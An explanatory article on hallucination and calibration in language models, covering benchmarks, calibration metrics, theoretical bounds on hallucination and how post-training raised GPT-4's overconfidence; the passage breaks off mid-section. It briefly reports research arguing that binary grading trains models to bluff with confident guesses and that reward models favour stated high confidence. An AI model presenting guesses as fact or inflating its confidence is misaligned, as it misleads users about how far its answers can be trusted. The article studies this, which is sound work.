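# Hallucination and calibration across successive generations of frontier language models

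## What hallucination and calibration mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it learned from a huge collection of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers are fluent but sometimes false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each answer in a batch, about 70% of them are correct.

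Hallucination and calibration are related because a model that could identify its unreliable answers could withhold them. Researchers measure the two separately, though, and a new model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

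A reader checks a claim like that against the world, and can also check it against a document if the model was given one. A claim in a summary or answer is unfaithful if the supplied document does not support it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but an unfaithful claim can also be true. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built largely at Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful.

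A model can also invent a source, such as a paper, book or court decision that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. No model gave the right title or year. An invented source is a kind of false claim, but it deserves separate treatment because a catalogue search can settle whether the source exists, and because a fake reference makes the claim it is cited for look supported, whether or not that claim is true.

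Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and call agreement with the real world "factuality". Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, 2021, the answer is false, but by their definition it is not a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. They argue that the distinction is useful in practice because teaching a model to decline when unsure removes hallucinations without adding knowledge, whereas giving it new documents adds knowledge. However, outsiders can rarely inspect a frontier model's training data, and their own benchmark, HalluLens, has to assume that Wikipedia was in it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead counts both kinds of failure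 as hallucinations, calling them factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. This wider definition is the workable one for comparing models from different companies, although it counts some outdated answers as hallucinations.

### How developers build a model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one model splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K). They then adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting pretrained model, also called a base model, continues text well but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

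All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative responses, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Reasoning models go through a further kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and training rewards the chains that end in a correct answer, typically on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

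This matters for calibration because pretraining pushes towards it and post-training need not. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument. Let $p$ be the true distribution of text and $\hat p$ the model's. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over real text, a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives a probability above a chosen threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is one again. The loss changes by

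$$-p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big),$$

and the slope of this at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. So if the model puts too much or too little total probability on the texts it considers likely, a small adjustment of $s$ would lower the loss, and training has not yet found the best nearby setting. Good pretraining should therefore shrink the gap to almost nothing. It is a modest result, since it concerns the total above a single threshold, and a model could pass that test and still be miscalibrated elsewhere. But reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead of this loss, so after it even the modest result no longer applies.

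A pretrained model can be calibrated in this sense and still state falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to guess any that it did not see in training. Kalai and colleagues show that, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. The bound applies only to calibrated models, so it does not cover a program that replies "I don't know" to everything, which makes no errors but models human text very badly.

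### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Most figures that developers publish come from sets of short questions that each have one checkable answer. An abstention is a response that declines to answer or states that the model does not know. The numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions are $c$, $i$ and $a$. For example, a hypothetical model that is asked 100 questions might have $c = 40$, $i = 50$ and $a = 10$.

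| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/(c+i+a)$ | 40/100 = 40% |
| Error rate | $i/(c+i+a)$ | 50/100 = 50% |
| Error rate among attempts | $i/(c+i)$ | 50/90 = 55.6% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | $i/(i+a)$ | 50/60 = 83.3% |

The name in the last row comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call this ratio simply the "hallucination rate". It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Of the 60 questions that the invented model failed to get right, it answered 50 wrongly and admitted ignorance on 10. Readers easily mistake this ratio for the chance that an answer is wrong, which is 55.6% for the invented model. The full formula also includes partly correct answers, such as "25" where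 the correct answer is 24.8, in the denominator but does not count them as wrong. The invented model has none.

Jackson and colleagues also combine right and wrong answers into an Omniscience Index, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100. The invented model scores −10. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

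Other benchmarks use the same counts under other names. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, whose grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, a response is marked incorrect if it names the right footballer and adds that another player may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure". SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" is one minus the error rate among attempts, and HalluLens's "hallucination rate, when not refused" is that error rate.

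Two of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 show how much the denominator matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined only 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35%. GPT-4o's accuracy is nine points higher, but the Omniscience formula, applied to the same counts, gives it a hallucination rate of 98%, compared with 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If two successive versions of a model differ in this way, the choice of denominator can determine whether the newer one looks better or worse.

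### Calibration, the reliability diagram and two scores

None of these ratios uses the model's confidence. Calibration does, and its standard definition predates chatbots. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied programs that sort images into categories and attach a confidence to each choice. With $\hat Y$ for the program's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

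$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers group answers with similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram usually doesn't show how many answers are in each group, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

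Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|,$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers and has accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. Here is a small case with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
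|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points | 4 points |

The ECE is 9 points, or 0.09. The model's average confidence (76%) and overall accuracy (75%) differ by only 1 point because overconfidence at high confidence and underconfidence at low confidence almost cancel out in the averages. They don't cancel in the ECE because its formula uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

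ECE depends on how one groups the predictions. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little.

A deeper weakness of ECE is that a model can score perfectly even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, two models might each be right half the time. The first assigns 50% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 10% confidence to the rest, of which 10% are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

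The Brier score separates them. For $n$ answers with confidence $f_k$, and an outcome $o_k$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(f_k - o_k)^2,$$

and lower is better. The model that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25, and the discriminating one scores 0.09. The model in the table scores 0.198. That is slightly worse than the 0.1875 it would get by writing 75% beside every answer, so its confidence levels carry less than no information.

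The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport what they thought. Squared error meets this aim because, if the real chance of being right is $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score $q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$ is lowest at exactly $f = q$. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. Brier also warned that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that the forecasts are useful, a limitation that applies to ECE as well.

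A well-calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. One that gets 30 of 100 questions right and attaches 30% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues found in the experiment that made calibration a popular subject. They compared a 5-layer image network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. The newer network made fewer mistakes but was far too confident, while the older one's confidence closely matched its accuracy. They argue that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can reduce its loss further only by raising its confidence in them, and that the extra confidence carries over to new images, including ones it gets wrong.

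More accurate models are not always worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied a later generation of image classifiers and found that the most recent models were among the best calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to calibration, and both have to be measured.

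### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A weather forecaster announces a percentage. With a language model, the researcher has to decide where to look for one.

**Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the words of an answer. It is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.72. This figure mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model asked to describe someone in a story who practised for months for a driving exam. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and the near-synonym "dedicated" 0.94. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of several paraphrases. Another is to list the options in the question and read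 the probability of the letter A, B or C, so the answer can't be reworded.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues have a model propose an answer, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "True", which they call P(True). They also train a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it will answer correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know".

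**Agreement among repeated samples** can be used to measure confidence without access to the model's internal probabilities. Wei and colleagues put each SimpleQA question to a model 100 times and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays are a small example of the same test. When a model replies directly and the software samples from its unaltered probabilities, this share roughly estimates the answer's token probability. With a reasoning model, it also reflects disagreement between chains of thought. Agreement cannot expose a misconception that the model repeats in all 100 samples, because the measured confidence would be 100%.

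**Stated confidence** is the confidence level a model writes out, in words or as a percentage, usually because the prompt asks for it. This is the form users see, but it is generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the probabilities that produced the answer. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that how often o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gave the same answer across repeated samples roughly matched its accuracy. The percentages it stated were consistently too high, so whether it counts as well calibrated depends on which measure is used.

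**The choice to abstain** reveals only whether the model's confidence fell below some threshold, and the threshold depends on what a wrong answer costs. Under plain right-or-wrong grading a wrong answer costs nothing, so a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, and they argue that developers who optimise for such tests train their models to bluff. Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and to take off $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model whose chance of being right is $q$ then expects

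$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$. A target of 90% means a penalty of nine points. The Omniscience Index, with its penalty of one point, puts the break-even at 50%, and the prompt for AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Two models with identical token probabilities could still decline at very different rates, if post-training has left one of them readier to guess.

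## Pretrained models: confidence that matches accuracy better as models grow

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a large modern image classifier was far more overconfident than a small old one. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for language models when they compared two sizes of T5, a pretrained model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from several public datasets. The version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 31% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.231. The version with 11 billion got 36% right and had an ECE of 0.206. For UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on question answering, ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.067 between the same two sizes.

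Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the paper mainly found that these models were poorly calibrated. Most of their confidence values were close to 0% or 100%, even for wrong answers. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put almost all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis, the correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that size improved calibration because language models have so much more training data. When most of the training text is new to a model, it continues to predict some passages badly, so it can't lower its loss just by becoming more confident, as Guo and colleagues think large image networks do.

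### Four sizes at Anthropic

Kadavath and colleagues ran a much fuller test in 2022, on pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They listed lettered options under each question and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. For example, the options for a question about who was the first US president were (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

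In this format the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy closely, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, whose logic questions are hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Kadavath and colleagues report that the BIG-bench collaboration had already found that calibration improved with size for a wide range of models on its own tasks.

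But calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which doesn't letter the options and requires the model to write out its choice in full. It was worse still when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, this change sharply reduced accuracy, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option far too rarely. Even 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. To use "none of the above" correctly, a model has to judge whether each option is right in itself, instead of only comparing the options with one another. This is closer to what a user needs when a question comes without options.

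### Can a model judge its own answers?

Kadavath and colleagues next showed the models a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, except for some overconfidence near 0% and 100%.

Judging a model's own answers was harder, probably because the model already rates its own mistakes as plausible. Without solved examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, right or wrong. With 20 examples, calibration became reasonable. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped with short answers, but it helped less with code and mathematical word problems.

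P(True) was useful as a filter because answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. Comparisons between sizes need care because the small models got nearly every coding problem wrong, and such a model can look well calibrated just by giving every answer a score near zero.

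P(IK) is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without a proposed answer. To train this prediction, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia set, 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often weren't on other tasks. The table gives results for the largest model, first with training on trivia alone and then with training on the first four tasks together. AUROC is the probability that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it usually can't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

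| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words in stories) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

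Confidence scores can rank questions well on a new task even when the percentages are wrong. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its percentages were inaccurate. Training that included arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that results from assigning 50% to every question. On GSM8K, which was in neither training set, the extra training tasks turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

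P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt, although the training had used only questions without added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, then compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 48% and 41%. These scores reflect some self-knowledge, but general difficulty seems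 to account for most of them.

All these results concern pretrained models. An RLHF-trained version looked badly miscalibrated until Kadavath and colleagues flattened its probabilities, which suggests the calibration comes from the pretraining objective.

### Why predicting the next token favours calibration

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, puts 90% on its chosen answer every time, and is right 70% of the time. Pretraining penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so its average loss is

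$$0.7\,(-\ln 0.9) + 0.3\,(-\ln 0.1) \approx 0.76.$$

If the model put 70% on the same choices, its loss would fall to about 0.61. More generally, if the chance of being right is $q$ and the confidence is $f$, the expected loss is $-q\ln f-(1-q)\ln(1-f)$. Its slope is $(f-q)/\big(f(1-f)\big)$, which is zero only at $f=q$, so the expected loss is lowest when confidence equals the chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another.

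The model can make this gain just by lowering every 90% to 70%, without learning any new facts. A large network can easily represent such a simple adjustment, so training should find it. Kalai and colleagues' rescaling argument applies the same idea to whole texts.

This explains why a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy shouldn't survive pretraining on text like the model's training data. It doesn't guarantee calibration on lettered exam questions, especially those with an unusual last option, because such questions can only be a tiny part of that text. It also doesn't imply that larger models should be better calibrated. A likely reason they are is that a larger network can make a separate correction for each kind of question, while a small one can make only a few crude corrections. But the evidence for the size trend is experimental, and the theory is only compatible with it.

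### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the date it writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees a definite date and cannot tell how low its probability was.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Their example is a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole posts of this kind, nearly all of them will be false. No rule connects the person to the restaurant, so a model that hasn't read about that lunch cannot infer where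 the person ate.

They assume ideal training data, in which every document is true and contains at most one such fact. Calibration here concerns whole claims. If one collects all the claims that the model produces with some given probability, those claims must on average be equally common in real text. The argument then has four steps:

1. Count the facts that appear in exactly one training document, and divide by the number of documents. Turing's estimate says that about this share of future documents will state facts that the training data lacks.
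2. A calibrated model has to give about the same total probability to claims it hasn't seen. If it gave them less, it would be putting too much on the claims it has seen.
3. Among unseen claims, the model can't tell the true ones from the false ones.
4. False claims vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that probability falls on falsehoods.

With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, the hallucination rate $h$ satisfies

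$$h \;\ge\; u - \kappa - 300\,r - \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $u$ is the share of facts seen once, $\kappa$ is the model's miscalibration, $r$ is the ratio of true claims to false ones, and $n$ is the number of documents. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all lunch posts report something that no other post reports. Suppose there are a million posts, and a million possible false claims for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 49% of the lunch posts it writes. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the guarantee drops to 39%.

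This bound can't be raised by much. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that repeats a fact from its training data with probability $1-u$ and otherwise picks an unseen claim at random. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $u$.

The bound also helps identify falsehoods that have another cause. Publications tend to appear many times, in catalogues, on CVs and in other papers' references, so few are one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent references, and suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. There is also no statistical need for arithmetic errors, because a model can learn the rule.

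### Producing a valid answer is harder than recognising one

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the bound to models that respond to questions and may reply "I don't know". It does so by comparing the task of producing a response with the task of labeling a given response as valid or wrong, which they call Is-It-Valid. In the Is-It-Valid test, half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors.

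Any language model can serve as a classifier for the second task. Suppose that each question has $v$ valid responses and $w$ wrong ones, and label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/w$. If this classifier mislabels a share $m$ of the test, the model's error rate $e$ when it produces responses satisfies

$$e \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{v}{w} - \kappa.$$

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a wrong response, the model gives that response a probability above $1/w$, so the share of wrong responses it accepts can't exceed the model's chance of producing one of them. If it rejects a valid response, the model gives low probability to a response that appears in real text. A calibrated model must produce low-probability responses about as often as they appear in real text. Few of them are valid, and each valid one has a probability of at most $1/w$, so nearly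 all the low-probability responses the model produces must be wrong. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because valid and wrong responses each make up half the test.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It can't tell right dates from wrong ones for these people, so it mislabels half of that part of the test, or 10% of the whole. Even if it makes no other mistakes and is perfectly calibrated, its error rate when it answers is at least $0.20 - 2/364$, or 19.5%.

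In practice one has to estimate the share of unseen birthdays from the share seen once, which lowers the guaranteed error rate by a further $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training statements. If 20 million of 100 million statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With a million statements and the same proportion, it is under 8%. The simple rule that 20% seen once means at least 20% hallucinated is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The 2023 bound gives no guarantee for birthdays, because its third term is $300/364$, or 0.82.

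The comparison between the two tasks also applies to errors that don't come from missing facts, because anything that makes valid responses hard to recognise raises $m$. Older trigram models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it is wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put miscounted letters in the same category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 reported two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

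### What the bound assumes, and how a model can escape it

Some of the assumptions make the result stronger, because real training data contains falsehoods and real prompts often differ from the training text, both of which should add errors. Other assumptions could weaken it. Kalai and Vempala assume that unseen claims are about equally likely to be true. This fails for a person who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and get more lunches right. They also concede that documents with several facts might lower the minimum.

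The calibration condition is the hardest to check. Jiang and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues measured whether a model's probabilities for a few listed options matched its accuracy. The 2023 theorem requires calibration over all the claims a model might write, which Kalai and Vempala admit is intractable to measure for many models. The 2025 version requires calibration only at a single threshold, which one could estimate by comparing real text with the model's output. Still, good calibration on BIG-bench doesn't show that a model meets either condition.

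Even if a model does meet it, both papers say that hallucination isn't inevitable for the assistants developers build from the model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could avoid hallucination by replying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule this out, because such a program is badly miscalibrated as a model of text. If people answer 90% of a set of questions in the training data and a model answers none of them, then $\kappa$ is 0.9, and the bound guarantees nothing.

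That kind of miscalibration need not harm users. The theorems compare a model's output with what people write, whereas a user cares whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model could keep accurate probabilities for its candidate answers, decline to answer whenever even the likeliest one is improbable, and so rarely state a falsehood. The P(True) and P(IK) results suggest that large pretrained models contain much of the information needed for this, at least on familiar kinds of question. Whether an assistant uses it depends on post-training, where developers may have reason to reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

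## GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after, about ten times higher.

The diagrams plot the probability the model gave each of the letters A, B, C and D. The pretrained model's points lie very close to the diagonal. The post-trained model's points lie an average of 7.4 percentage points away from it.

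This average probably understates the error in the option the model chooses. Suppose a model puts 90% on its choice and is right 70% of the time, so its confidence in that option is 20 points too high. Together, the other three options get 10% but are correct 30% of the time, so each is about 7 points too low. The average error over all four options is then 10 points, half the error in the chosen one. If OpenAI averaged over all four options, as the diagrams suggest, a gap of 7.4 points could mean about 15 points of overconfidence in the chosen option.

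On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, GPT-4 scored equally well on average before and after post-training, so post-training probably damaged its calibration by changing its confidence, not by removing knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved it a lot.

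The label on the second diagram is "ppo", short for proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers usually do instruction tuning before reinforcement learning, but OpenAI published no diagram for the model between the two steps and no details of the training method. It also gave no calibration results for other tasks or for freely written answers. The test used lettered options, the format in which Kadavath and colleagues found pretrained models best calibrated, so the pretrained model's calibration error of 0.007 may be lower than it would be in other formats.

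GPT-4 could be less well calibrated than its pretrained version and still be better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 assigned its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

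### How post-training can distort confidence

There are three main explanations, and they could all be true at once.

**Reward maximisation** concentrates probability on the best-rewarded answer. Take a large group of questions on which a model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time and its alternative 30% of the time. Pretraining pushes the model towards giving them 70% and 30%. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite with probability $p$, it earns

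$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

points on average, which is highest at $p = 1$. The model earns the most by always giving its favourite, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

In practice developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original probabilities, which stops the model from going all the way. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best compromise is

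$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/3$, the odds of 7 to 3 grow by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, and the model's confidence rises from 70% to 89%.

**Reward models**, which learn to predict people's preferences in RLHF, also give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. They may learn this bias from people who go by tone when they can't easily check the facts. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards "I'm 95% sure" and away from "I think". This explains overconfident prose better than it explains the GPT-4 diagrams, which used the probabilities of single letters.

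Instruction tuning may teach a model to assert facts it hasn't learned. Suppose a training example contains a question about an obscure chemist's birthday and the correct date, which its writer looked up. If the date wasn't in the pretraining data, the example can't help the model with the next chemist's birthday, but it can teach it to give definite answers in a firm tone. The model may then assign high probability to a made-up date. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect.

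### Sharpening probabilities and flattening them again

Overconfidence of this kind often resembles the effect of raising every probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to one. The table shows what a power of 2.5 does to a perfectly calibrated model on two-option questions.

| Accuracy and original confidence | Confidence after sharpening | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 13 points |
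| 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| 90% | 99.6% | 10 points |

The model still assigns the highest probability to the same options, so its accuracy is unchanged. But if the three groups are equally large, its ECE rises from zero to 14 points.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, can undo this. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

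where a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T = 2.5$, the 89% in the table goes back to 70%. Nobody knows the right temperature for a real model in advance, so researchers usually choose the one that gives the lowest log loss on a set of examples with known answers.

Kadavath and colleagues flattened the probabilities of their RLHF-trained model by setting its temperature to 2.5. This single setting largely fixed the model's calibration on three different tests.

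The reward calculation above suggests why one temperature can work so well. With $\beta = 1/3$, it turns 60%, 70% and 90% into 73%, 89% and 99.0%, which is almost the same as raising the probabilities to the power 2.5. The match isn't exact, and a temperature of 2.5 brings 99.0% back to 86% instead of 90%. Stronger reinforcement learning could produce larger mismatches, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that it might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

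### Which stage does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured calibration at each stage of training. They used three tasks: predicting a token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. Their pretrained models were the eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On ordinary text, every size had an ECE below 0.1. On MMLU, accuracy was little better than chance at every size, but ECE still fell steadily as size increased.

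One study of post-training started with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. Instruction tuning worsened its calibration on all three tasks, while its accuracy stayed roughly stable. Calibration suffered more with synthetic instruction data such as Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated. RLHF did little further damage. Updating only a small number of the model's parameters during instruction tuning limited the harm, which fits the idea that updating the full network makes it memorise a small set of examples and become overconfident.

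Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, blame a different stage. They studied what they call semantic calibration, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They collected 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the agreement among them as the measure of confidence. They counted the model as correct if the largest group was correct.

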